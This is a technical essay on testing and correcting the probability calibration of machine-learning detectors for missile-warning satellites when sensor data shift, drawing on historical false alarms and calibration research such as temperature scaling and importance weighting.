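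The papers are evidence of what Chinese researchers study, but they don't establish what the Chinese military has put into service. Richter and Tom, both students at the University of California, Berkeley, say they can't tell with high confidence whether China requires two sources. They lean towards thinking that a strict rule is not a priority, partly because they found little discussion of one in Chinese journals. That is weak evidence, since a military could easily keep such a rule secret. Richter and Tom also cite two studies, with authors from the Air Force Early Warning Academy, of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

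### How the data can change

The table lists the main ways a warning sensor's data can differ from a detector's training data. The last column gives the usual kind of shift, though one change often causes several kinds.

| Source | What changes | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| New satellite or orbit | Sharpness, sensitivity, viewing angle, movement of the background | Covariate shift, often with a change in the share of real launches |
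| Ageing or damaged detector | More noise, dead or stuck pixels | Covariate shift, until plumes and glints look alike and the link between input and label changes too |
| Cloud and sun glint | Dimmer plumes, bright reflections | Covariate shift |
| Unfamiliar background | Different terrain, or heat sources such as fires and volcanoes | Covariate shift for terrain, a new kind of event for an unknown heat source |
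| New motor or trajectory | A weaker or shorter plume, a path that turns | Covariate shift if "missile" is still the correct label |
| Deliberate deception | Harmless objects that resemble missiles, or the reverse | A change in the link between input and label |
| War or crisis | More launches | Prior probability shift |

New satellites are the most predictable of these conditions. The Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The programme had launched 23 satellites, the first in 1970. SBIRS remains in service, but its successor passed its environmental tests in 2025, according to Lockheed Martin's *First Next Gen GEO Based Missile Warning Satellite Successfully Completes Environmental Testing* (2025). Other new satellites will fly much lower. Collins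 (2026), in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*, expected the first of a medium-orbit group to launch in late 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes a government audit that describes a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit.

A geosynchronous satellite views the same terrain all day, while one in low orbit passes over desert, sea and ice in a single orbit. The background in the low satellite's images keeps changing, and it views each plume from a different angle and distance. According to Space Operations Command, FORGE is to process data from SBIRS and the new satellites in all these orbits.

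Northrop Grumman built its false-track software from an archive of real and false SBIRS tracks, but a new satellite has no such archive. At about five real events a month, it would take a year and a half to collect 100, even if one satellite saw them all. Events accumulate faster during wars. Lockheed Martin credits SBIRS with detecting hundreds of missiles fired at Israel in 2024, but those launches came from one region, and regional missiles may look quite different from an intercontinental attack. No archive contains a real nuclear attack, so a detector of such attacks has to learn from tests, other launches and simulations.

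Higher sensitivity usually also changes the share of detections that are real launches. Stengel told C4ISRNet that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. An older article in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives over 300 missile events and over 10,000 events of interest in a typical year, or roughly 33 events of interest per missile. If that ratio were comparable with the later one of 1,200 to 1, a detection scored at 95% by a detector calibrated at the old ratio would have only about a 34% chance of being a real launch at the new one. The two counts probably use different definitions, so the real change may be much smaller.

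Damage to a satellite's sensors is most likely in a war, when a wrong probability would be most dangerous. Albon (2024), in *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*, reported that the Space Force was considering how to protect such satellites from nuclear effects. According to the audit that The Cipher Brief quotes, China is also developing directed-energy weapons that could threaten satellites. Sensors also age, but this is slower, and engineers can measure it as it happens. The last two Defense Support Program satellites had spent at least 18 years in orbit, and a detector calibrated on a satellite's early data could drift a long way in that time.

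Stengel said that Northrop Grumman also has to update its training scenarios when countries modify their weapons or build new ones. This works only for weapons that someone has already observed or can simulate well. Hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre in flight, are a particular concern. According to the audit, current satellites do not easily detect, identify or track some of the new designs.

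Deception differs from the other sources because an opponent chooses it. The military already expects to face decoys, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a February 2026 request for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles. A successful decoy resembles the missiles in the detector's training data, so a method that lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs would not help.

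### Three false alarms

False alarms from 1960, 1983 and 1995 show the sort of event that a training set can lack. None of the warning systems involved was a neural network, so these cases are not evidence of how one would behave.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up strong echoes from the rising moon, which lay in the direction of a possible Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the US command centre, NORAD, received warning of a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". He doesn't explain how the system produced this figure, and he notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others near panic. The system had not predicted any impact points, and NORAD treated the alarm as false. Taken literally, the figure means that only one such warning in 1,000 is wrong, but no new radar has a long enough record to support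 that.

A radio pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. If a radar matches each echo to its most recent pulse, the moon can appear far closer than it is. Wright says that nobody had considered this problem when designing the system, which makes the moon a new kind of event. A learned detector would have needed recordings of moonrise labelled as harmless. Engineers could easily have collected these by running the radar for a few weeks before anyone relied on its alarms. They fixed the original problem within weeks.

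Rarer objects are harder to prepare for. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relates that on the night of 26 September 1983, a computer algorithm in the Soviet satellite warning system reported one launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty crew found no fault in the equipment or the software. But the operators could also view the satellite's picture directly, and it didn't confirm a launch. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. According to Shipler (2022), he later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. Shipler adds that the investigation blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds, while Podvig writes that the software reportedly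 misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

This was covariate shift. Clouds and sunlight are ordinary in a satellite's view, and the correct label for a cloud had not changed, but the software could not handle this combination of cloud, sun and viewing angle. The Soviet Union had formally accepted the system in December 1982, so this was its first September in service. A learned detector would have needed launch-free images from the same orbits, with high cloud, over a full year of sun angles. If the reflections looked just like plumes to the infrared sensor, those images might not have been enough, and the detector would also have needed visible-light images as an input.

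Petrov doubted the alert partly because of things he knew that no image could show. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew that the new system was unreliable. The Arms Control Association repeats his later claim that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but Podvig believes it went up the chain of command automatically. Podvig also argues that the danger was somewhat exaggerated, because others would probably have recognised the alarm as false and Soviet procedure did not call for an immediate launch. Officers dismissed three other nuclear alarms because satellites showed no massive attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, but in 1983 the satellites themselves were the source of the error.

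The 1995 case involved a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists launched from northern Norway on 25 January to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. Podvig thinks the system generated an alarm, most likely because Norway's advance notice never reached the radar's operators. The rocket's size may also have mattered, since it was much larger than any launched from that site before. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal, but Podvig finds the evidence strongly against it.

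Whether this counts as a detector error depends on what the detector is meant to estimate. A detector that estimates the probability of a rocket launch would have been right to report 99%. For an attack detector, the flight was a new kind of harmless event, a research rocket with the size and path of something more threatening. Examples of large research rockets in the training data would have helped. But if research rockets and missiles can produce the same early track, the detector also needs the launch notice, or it should give a probability well short of certainty.

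Some false alarms have causes other than unfamiliar data. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar unit ran its combat computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling his superiors. An alarm about a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and the army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. A well-calibrated detector would probably have raised the same alarm, because the simulated data imitated a real attack. Only a record of where the data came from could have revealed the mistake.

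## Testing a detector's probabilities on conditions left out of training

Engineers can't test a detector on data from a satellite that hasn't launched yet, but they can treat an existing satellite as new. They train the detector without any data from that satellite, then check the detector's probabilities on events the satellite recorded. They can leave out a background, a season or a type of rocket in the same way.

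### Leaving out whole conditions

The usual test sets aside a random share of the events. These come from the same satellites, backgrounds and weather as the training events, so the test measures calibration only under the conditions seen in training. Calibration error can be much larger under other conditions. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a small network calibrated on two collections of handwritten and photographed digits had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1.5% on those collections and about 16% on a third.

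Leaving out whole conditions takes five steps:

1. Label every recorded event with its sensor condition.
2. Choose one condition and remove all of its events, both from the training set and from the held-out data for correcting the probabilities.
3. Train the detector on the remaining conditions, and fit any correction (such as temperature scaling) on them too.
4. Measure calibration on the omitted condition alone.
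5. Put its events back, remove the next condition and repeat.

The omitted events must not influence any choice made in developing the detector. If engineers train ten versions and keep the one with the best calibration on the omitted events, those events have in effect become training data. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed their training settings using only clean data, because nobody has the shifted data in advance. If several satellites recorded the same launch, all of its tracks should go in the same set, either training or test.

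Conditions also overlap. When one satellite's images are left out of training, the other satellites' images still show the same kinds of background. When snowy scenes are left out, training still includes other images from the same instrument. It is therefore worth leaving out some combinations too, such as one satellite's images together with all snowy scenes.

*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) compares a correction fitted on familiar data with one fitted on a small labelled part of the new data and tested on the rest. For a new satellite, the first result estimates how good the probabilities would be at first, and the second estimates how good they could become after analysts had labelled some events. If the second result is still poor, labelling a few events won't fix the detector, and it probably needs retraining.

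Each round trains a different network, so the test evaluates a method of building detectors more than any particular detector. The deployed detector is normally trained on all the conditions. It should handle unfamiliar data at least as well as the test versions did, but that is an assumption.

### Why pooled results mislead

It is tempting to combine the omitted conditions into one large test set, which gives a more precise answer to the wrong question. Here are 1,000 tracks that a detector scores as launches:

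| Condition | Tracks | Mean launch probability | Share that are launches | Share minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 900 | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Sun glint | 100 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The detector is slightly underconfident in clear sky and badly overconfident in sun glint. Because there are nine times as many clear-sky tracks, the two errors cancel exactly in the average over all tracks.

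Grouping the tracks by confidence can reveal the problem, but only if the group boundaries happen to fall in the right place. If every clear-sky probability is below 0.9 and every glint probability is above it, two groups divided at 0.9 give an ECE of 0.09, while a single group from 0.8 to 1.0 gives zero. If the detector had assigned 0.86 to all 1,000 tracks, no grouping by confidence could separate the clear-sky tracks from the glint tracks, and one would have to sort them by condition.

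*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in fairness. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but wrong about the members who can easily repay. The paper's stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen family of groups, which may overlap.

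The groups have to be identifiable from the input, before anyone knows the outcome. If analysts apply the label "sun glint" only to tracks they have dismissed, for example, the group can't contain any launches, and any detector will look overconfident on it. They should instead define the condition by sun angle, cloud and viewing direction, and include the real launches that happened under those conditions.

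Multicalibration also requires someone to specify the groups in advance. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, list this among the reasons companies have made little use of it. For a warning system, instruments and sun angles are obvious ways to define groups, but nobody had thought to include the moon before its radar echoes caused a false missile warning in 1960.

Even a test that uses groups can hide large errors in small conditions. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a measure weighted by group size can be small when the error within a small group is large. Under that weighting, sun glint in the table would contribute only 0.045 instead of 0.45. The paper therefore also computes ECE within each group and reports the worst. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) reports the average and worst results over 22 held-out test conditions.

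### What to measure within each condition

Most published ECE figures compare a network's confidence in its predicted class with its accuracy. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, distinguish this from calibration for each class separately. If a system gave a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, a doctor would want both probabilities to be calibrated, because the less likely class may be the one that matters.

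Comparing launch probabilities with launch frequencies stops an attack detector's false alarms from cancelling against its correct "no launch" predictions, but alarms can still be too rare to have much effect on the average calibration error. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 events under a condition left out of training. It predicts "no launch" for 9,900 of them with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. It gives the other 100 a launch probability of 95%, but only half are launches. The ECE is 0.0045, which looks excellent, although the launch probabilities for the alarms are too high by 0.45, so the results should report calibration for alarms separately.

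ECE also depends on the confidence groups, which most papers call bins. Wide bins hide errors, because overconfidence in one part of a bin cancels underconfidence in another. Kumar and colleagues corrected a network's probabilities and then measured a calibration error of about 0.02 on ImageNet with 15 bins. With finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as large. Most of the 15 bins may also hold few predictions. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that when bins have equal width, most of an image network's confidences fall into just one or two of them.

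Narrow bins, by contrast, tend to overstate calibration error. Even with perfect probabilities, the share of launches in a small bin will be a little too high or too low by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as an error. For 100 alarms that all have a correct probability of about 80%, the average ECE is 0.03 with one bin and 0.07 with five bins of 20. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 predictions and 15 bins, and it consistently appeared to have a large calibration error.

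This bias tends to exaggerate the effect of dataset shift. Minderer and colleagues show that it is generally larger when accuracy is near 50%. With 20 predictions per bin, a perfectly calibrated detector that is right 95% of the time has an average ECE of about 0.04, while one that is right 60% of the time has an average ECE of about 0.09. A condition left out of training is usually harder than clean data and has fewer events, so its ECE would be higher even if the detector were just as well calibrated on it.

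A simple check is to draw simulated launches at random as if the detector's stated probabilities were correct, then calculate the ECE of those probabilities against the simulated launches. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated detector would get with the same events and bins. Only a measured ECE above that range is good evidence of miscalibration.

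Roelofs and colleagues found that putting the same number of predictions in each bin also reduced the bias of the ECE estimate. They suggest adding bins for as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. For each of ten networks, they used ECE estimates to choose the best of three corrections. The standard ECE led to the same choice as a more careful estimate for three networks, and their version did for seven. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper limit on the bias that is lowest when the number of bins grows as the cube root of the sample size. Doubling the number of bins would then take eight times as many events, so a condition with a few dozen alarms supports only a handful of bins.

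The signed gap, taken over all the alarms from one condition, needs no bins and isn't biased by small samples. Its sign shows whether the detector overstates or understates the probability of an attack, which call for different responses. Errors can still cancel within a condition, for instance between thin and thick cloud, so the signed gap should supplement ECE.

Neither figure would expose a detector that gives every event the average launch rate, but a proper score such as the Brier score would. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss (another name for NLL) as its main measures and ECE with equally filled bins as a secondary one. The problem also appeared in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments. Methods that sort predictions into bins and replace them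 with one value per bin did well on ECE but often made the predictions worse by Brier score.

A Brier score is hard to compare between conditions, since it may rise just because plumes are harder to distinguish from glint. Berta and colleagues instead compare the score on the same events before and after a correction. A correction that uses only the detector's probabilities can't make the detector better at separating launches from glint, so any improvement in the expected score must come from calibration.

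### How many events a condition needs

If $n$ independent events have an observed launch rate $q$, the approximate 95% margin on that rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For an observed rate of 0.80, the margin of error is 0.18 with 20 events and 0.08 with 100. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 246 events.

Twenty events can still expose a serious error. Suppose a detector gave all of them a launch probability of 95% and 16 were launches. If 95% were correct, 16 or fewer launches would occur only 1.6% of the time, so the detector is very probably overconfident. This direct calculation is better than the margin formula, which is crude for so few events and gives a range of about 62% to 98%, which includes 95%. The sample is too small to tell whether the right figure is 65% or 90%.

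Both calculations assume that the events are independent, but events in satellite data often aren't. Fifty missiles in one salvo share a launch site, a design and the weather. If 100 tracks came from ten satellite passes with ten tracks each, and outcomes within a pass had a correlation of 0.3, the tracks would provide about as much information as 27 independent events, and the margin would be 0.15 instead of 0.08. Engineers should therefore resample whole passes or salvos when they estimate a margin by resampling.

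Even a perfectly calibrated detector will fall outside its 95% margin on about one condition in 20 by chance. The worst result in a table is therefore partly due to chance, and that condition is worth testing again on new events before anyone redesigns the detector to address it.

The number of omitted conditions is also a sample size. If a detector stays within tolerance on all ten, its failure rate on further conditions could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit), even if the ten were drawn at random from the conditions it will meet. A satellite with a new type of sensor isn't a random draw from earlier satellites, so the true risk could be higher.

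Very small attack probabilities are practically impossible to check, because confirming a stated risk of one in a million would require many millions of comparable events, including several real attacks.

### Real launches, simulations and artificial corruptions

Real launches are the best evidence that a detector works with an actual sensor. Space launches are especially convenient because there are more than 200 orbital attempts a year and operators usually announce the time and place. They can show whether the detector assigns a sensible probability to a plume seen by a new satellite. But they come from a limited number of sites, many use the same few rockets, and a large space rocket doesn't burn like a small missile. Missile tests are closer to an actual attack, but there are fewer of them, and they too tend to use established ranges. Neither kind of launch can show how a detector would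 treat hundreds of missiles launched together.

Data without launches are much easier to get than data with them. A new satellite starts recording clouds, fires and glint on its first day, so engineers can count false alarms long before they have enough launches to measure calibration. When they combine launches and harmless events in one test set, they have to restore the real proportions. If the set contains every launch but only one in 100 of the harmless events, each harmless event should count 100 times. A single false alarm then affects the result much more, which widens the margin of error.

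Engineers can use simulated scenes to test conditions missing from the real data, such as salvos, new motors and satellites that don't exist yet, and they know the correct label for every simulated event. A simulation can reveal a failure, for example if a detector's confidence stays at 99% as simulated cloud hides the plume. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that the detector is calibrated. Simulating a million events makes the statistical margin of error tiny but doesn't reduce errors in the simulator, and a detector trained on the same simulator may share those errors. Engineers can measure some of the simulator's errors by simulating an existing satellite and comparing the results with its real data.

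Artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur or dead pixels added to real recordings, are the easiest option. They preserve the real background and the correct label, and they isolate one cause at a time. They are therefore well suited to specific questions, such as how many dead pixels a detector can tolerate before its probabilities become unreliable.

Synthetic image corruptions are a poor stand-in for natural shifts in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks on corrupted images and on a newly collected set of photographs. After accounting for each network's accuracy on clean images, the correlation between accuracy on the two was only 0.24. Some individual corruptions, including blur and changes in brightness, predicted accuracy on the new photographs better than the average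 over all corruptions did.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), using more than 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of training and shifted data sets. Results on corrupted images mostly followed results on clean images and showed little of the variation seen under real shifts. Corruptions were more informative for networks trained on artificial images and tested on real ones, so they may be useful for testing detectors trained on simulations.

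Both studies are mainly about accuracy, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration directly, using real changes of scanner, laboratory staining and location. A correction with leading results on corrupted photographs had no clear advantage over temperature scaling once both used the same extra data, and an add-on designed for dataset shift helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Minderer and colleagues' results give more support to testing on corruptions, because the network families whose calibration held up best on corrupted photographs were also among the best on natural shifts. Corruptions may therefore be more useful for choosing an architecture than for choosing a correction.

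In Wenzel and colleagues' study, the best predictor of accuracy on a new data set was accuracy on other shifted data sets left out of training. This supports testing a detector on conditions left out of training, although the evidence for calibration is less direct. ECE varied largely independently of accuracy in the study, so a detector that stays accurate on every omitted condition still needs a separate check of its probabilities.

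## Temperature scaling and other corrections made after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a detector's probabilities without retraining it, by changing how its logits turn into probabilities. It takes little compute, works on a network that someone else trained, and is often effective on clean data. But engineers need labelled events to fit the correction, and they may not have any yet for a new sensor.

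### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$. With two classes, the corrected probability is

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 100%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. The procedure has four steps:

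1. Set aside labelled events that the network did not see in training.
2. Run the network on them and record the logits.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on these events.
4. Divide every later logit by that $T$.

Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 held-out events a logit of 6 or −6, which is a confidence of 99.8%, and classifies 953 of them correctly. The average NLL is 0.28 at $T=1$, 0.19 at $T=2$ and 0.27 at $T=4$. The best temperature is almost exactly 2, which lowers the confidence to 95.3%, matching the accuracy.

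Real events have many different logits, and a single temperature can't fit them all. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the average NLL on the held-out events equals the NLL expected if the corrected probabilities were right. They also show that this temperature is easy to find, because the NLL is convex in $1/T$ and has a single lowest point, provided that the detector misclassifies at least one held-out event.

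If the classifier misclassifies none of the held-out examples, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and temperature scaling pushes every probability toward 0 or 100%. This could easily happen with a small held-out set. A detector that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 events. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly.

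Temperature scaling doesn't require access to the logits, because one can recover them from the probabilities, up to a constant that makes no difference. A military that buys a detector and sees only its probabilities could therefore still use the method.

Suppose that under a new sensor condition, only 60% of the events with a logit of 6 are launches. The correct logit for them is $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$, so $T$ would have to be $6/0.405$, or about 15. Fitting $T$ on clean data can't find this value, because the best temperature for clean data is 2. Keeping $T=2$ gives these events an average NLL of 1.25, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every event.

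### No temperature moves a probability across one half

With two classes, a probability is above one half exactly when its logit is positive. Dividing a positive number by a positive number gives a positive number, so for any $T>0$

$$z>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{z}{T}>0 \;\Rightarrow\; p_T>\frac{1}{2}$$

As $T$ grows, $p_T$ falls towards one half but never reaches it. If a detector gives a glint a 99.8% probability of being a launch, temperature scaling can lower that to 60% or 51%, but not below 50%. If only 20% of such events are launches, the stated probability remains more than 30 points too high, however high the temperature.

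With more than two classes, temperature scaling can lower the top class's probability below one half, but that class remains the most likely. For the three-class detector with logits of 4 for a launch, 1 for a wildfire and 0 for sunlight on cloud, $T=10$ lowers the launch probability from 94% to 41%.

Temperature scaling is popular partly because it never changes the predicted class, so it can't reduce accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. In the two-class case, a correction $az+b$ gives a logit of $b$ when $z=0$, so if $b$ isn't zero, some logits close to zero change sign, which changes the predicted class.

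A single temperature also leaves the order of events unchanged in a two-class detector. If operators investigate every event above 90%, raising the temperature reduces the number of alarms, but it removes real launches along with glints that have the same logit. Operators could get the same result by raising the alarm threshold instead.

Pulling probabilities towards 50% is also the wrong correction when launches are rare, because it raises the low probabilities given to harmless tracks. Suppose 10,000 harmless tracks each have a logit of −6. Their stated probabilities add up to about 25 launches, when the true number is zero. At $T=2$ they add up to 474. If engineers fit the temperature on data in which launches are much more common than in use, they could make the detector less confident about its alarms and badly overstate the risk everywhere else.

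### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling replaces the logit $z$ with $az+b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ by minimising NLL on held-out data. Temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). The offset $b$ shifts the logit at which the probability crosses one half. The table uses $a=0.5$ and $b=-2$, which puts the crossing at a logit of 4.

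| Original logit | Original probability | Temperature scaling, $T=2$ | Platt scaling, $a=0.5$, $b=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 | 0.378 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.047 |

Platt scaling can therefore turn a false launch into "no launch". It can also correct for a known change in how common launches are, since that correction only adds a constant to every logit. But as long as $a$ is positive, it doesn't change how the events are ranked, and neither does temperature scaling.

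Isotonic regression fits a step function to the held-out outcomes without assuming a formula for the curve. It minimizes squared error under one rule, that a higher score can't get a lower probability. Suppose four equal-sized groups of events, in order of rising score, have launch rates of 10%, 60%, 50% and 100%. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both 55%.

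The top step in this example is exactly 100%. Every later event with a score that high gets a launch probability of 1, and one false alarm among them makes the NLL infinite. If the top group held 100 events, a true launch rate of 99% could easily have produced 100 launches. Isotonic regression also gives the same probability to events with different scores, which loses some of the detector's ranking.

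In the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues compared these methods with many others and ranked each by its win rate, the share of the other methods it beat on Brier score. For two-class problems, the three best on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives, beta calibration and quadratic scaling. Beta calibration bends the curve differently at the high and low ends. Quadratic scaling adds a $z^2$ term, which helps when the logits of launches and non-launches have different spreads. But a quadratic curve always reverses direction somewhere, so on a new sensor with more extreme logits, a higher score could get a lower probability.

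The size of the benefit depended on the data. On tabular data with classical models, the best correction had a win rate of about 0.6 and the uncorrected model about 0.5, so correction made little difference. On two-class image tasks, Platt scaling had the highest win rate, over 0.8, while the uncorrected networks were below 0.2. The image result comes from only 13 experiments on three data sets, two of them medical, but an infrared detector's task is more like these than like classifying tabular data.

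In the benchmark, the version of Platt scaling in the widely used library scikit-learn also made the classical models worse. It worked on probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% are almost equal, although their odds differ by a factor of about 100, so a formula that starts from the probability gives them nearly the same output.

More flexible corrections didn't necessarily do better. Temperature scaling fits a single number, while matrix scaling fits one for every pair of classes. With many classes, matrix scaling overfitted and barely improved on temperature scaling. A version of matrix scaling that penalised large adjustments ranked first.

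CalArena fits and tests each correction on the same data set, so its ranking may not carry over to a new sensor. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

### Corrections fitted on clean data, tested on shifted data

Kalampalikis and colleagues measured how much a temperature fitted on clean images helps on corrupted ones. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, scaling with this temperature lowered the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 0.64 to 0.38 on clean images and from 2.03 to 1.19 on corrupted ones, presumably because the network was overconfident on both. After scaling, the NLL was still about three times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones.

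On rotated photographs of house numbers, the correction lowered the NLL from 5.29 to 3.05. This was still worse than the 2.30 that would result from giving each of the ten digits a 10% probability, even though the network was right 47% of the time, far better than chance.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, attribute such failures to the difficulty of the data, which they define as the ratio of wrong predictions to right ones. They drew calibration sets with different ratios from clean ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling worked well on clean test images when the ratio was close to the original 0.27, and worse as it moved away. Since all the photographs were of the familiar kind, a change in the error rate was enough to make the correction work poorly.

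The same thing happens in the example with a logit of 6. The best temperature is 2 when the detector is right 95.3% of the time, about 15 when it is right 60% of the time, and infinite when it is right 50% of the time or less. Choosing the temperature requires knowing the detector's accuracy under the new condition, which normally takes labels.

### With labels from the new condition

If analysts have labelled some events from the new sensor, engineers can refit the correction on those, but there will be few of them. Suppose 12 of 20 alarms with a logit of 6 are launches. The estimated launch rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 39% to 81%. Matching the top of that range takes a temperature of about 4, and matching lower rates takes higher temperatures. No temperature can match a rate of 50% or less, because dividing a positive logit by a temperature always leaves it positive.

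The labelled events also have to cover the range of scores. A temperature of 15 and an offset of −5.6 both turn a logit of 6 into 60%, so we can't use the 20 alarms to choose between the two corrections. But for an event with a logit of 3, the first gives a launch probability of 55% and the second gives 7%. It would be sensible to label some events that the detector scored lower, even though operators have less reason to look at those.

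### With unlabelled data: importance weighting

A new satellite produces plenty of unlabelled images from its first day. Importance weighting uses them to make the old labelled events resemble the new data. Each old event gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

so a type of scene that is ten times as common in the new data counts ten times as much. Under covariate shift, the weighted average loss on the old events is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the new ones:

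$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\cdot\text{loss}\,]$$

Engineers can fit a temperature by minimising the weighted loss, without a single new label.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities in $w(x)$. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it gives an image the probability $d(x)$ of being new, and there are $n_{\text{old}}$ old and $n_{\text{new}}$ new images, the weight is

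$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}$$

This is slightly circular, because the weights are right only if the second classifier is itself well calibrated.

Three papers used importance weighting to calibrate classifiers under dataset shift. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, proposed it after showing that ordinary temperature scaling could fail on shifted data, even for a network trained to adapt to the new data. Park and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, chose the temperature that minimises a weighted Brier score. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, introduced TransCal, which minimises a weighted expected calibration error (ECE) with extra terms to reduce the bias and noise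 that the weights introduce. They also found that methods for adapting a network to new data tend to improve its accuracy but worsen its calibration, so engineers who adapt a detector to a new satellite should check its probabilities again.

The price of weighting is that a few events can dominate the result. Suppose scenes at the edge of a cloud make up 1% of 10,000 labelled events but half of the new data. Each of the 100 cloud-edge events gets a weight of $0.5/0.01=50$, and each of the other 9,900 gets $0.5/0.99=0.505$. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted events the sample is worth is

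$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{100\cdot 50^2+9{,}900\cdot 0.505^2} \approx 396$$

The 10,000 events are therefore worth about 400. One mislabelled cloud-edge event counts as much as 99 ordinary ones.

If the labelled data contain no cloud-edge scenes, the weight would be $0.5/0$, which is undefined, and no other method can guarantee calibration on those scenes either. The software will still produce a number, because the second classifier always scores some old events as slightly more like the new ones. A new satellite could well be an extreme case, because if its images differ in sharpness or noise from every old image, the second classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, and the weights then contain almost no usable information about cloud or terrain.

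Even with perfect weights, a single temperature can leave the detector miscalibrated in particular kinds of scene. Suppose all events have a logit of 6 or −6, and the detector is right 95% of the time in ordinary scenes and 60% at cloud edges. If the two kinds of scene have equal weight, the weighted accuracy is 77.5%, which gives a temperature of 4.9. The detector then reports 77.5% confidence everywhere. It is calibrated on average for the new satellite, but underconfident in ordinary scenes and still overconfident at cloud edges.

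Zou and colleagues use the unlabelled data more simply. They fit one correction on the clean held-out data and another on a deliberately hard version of it, on which the network makes ten times as many mistakes as correct predictions. They then blend the two according to how far the network's average confidence falls on the new data. They report that this generally improved three existing corrections on shifted images without making them worse on clean ones.

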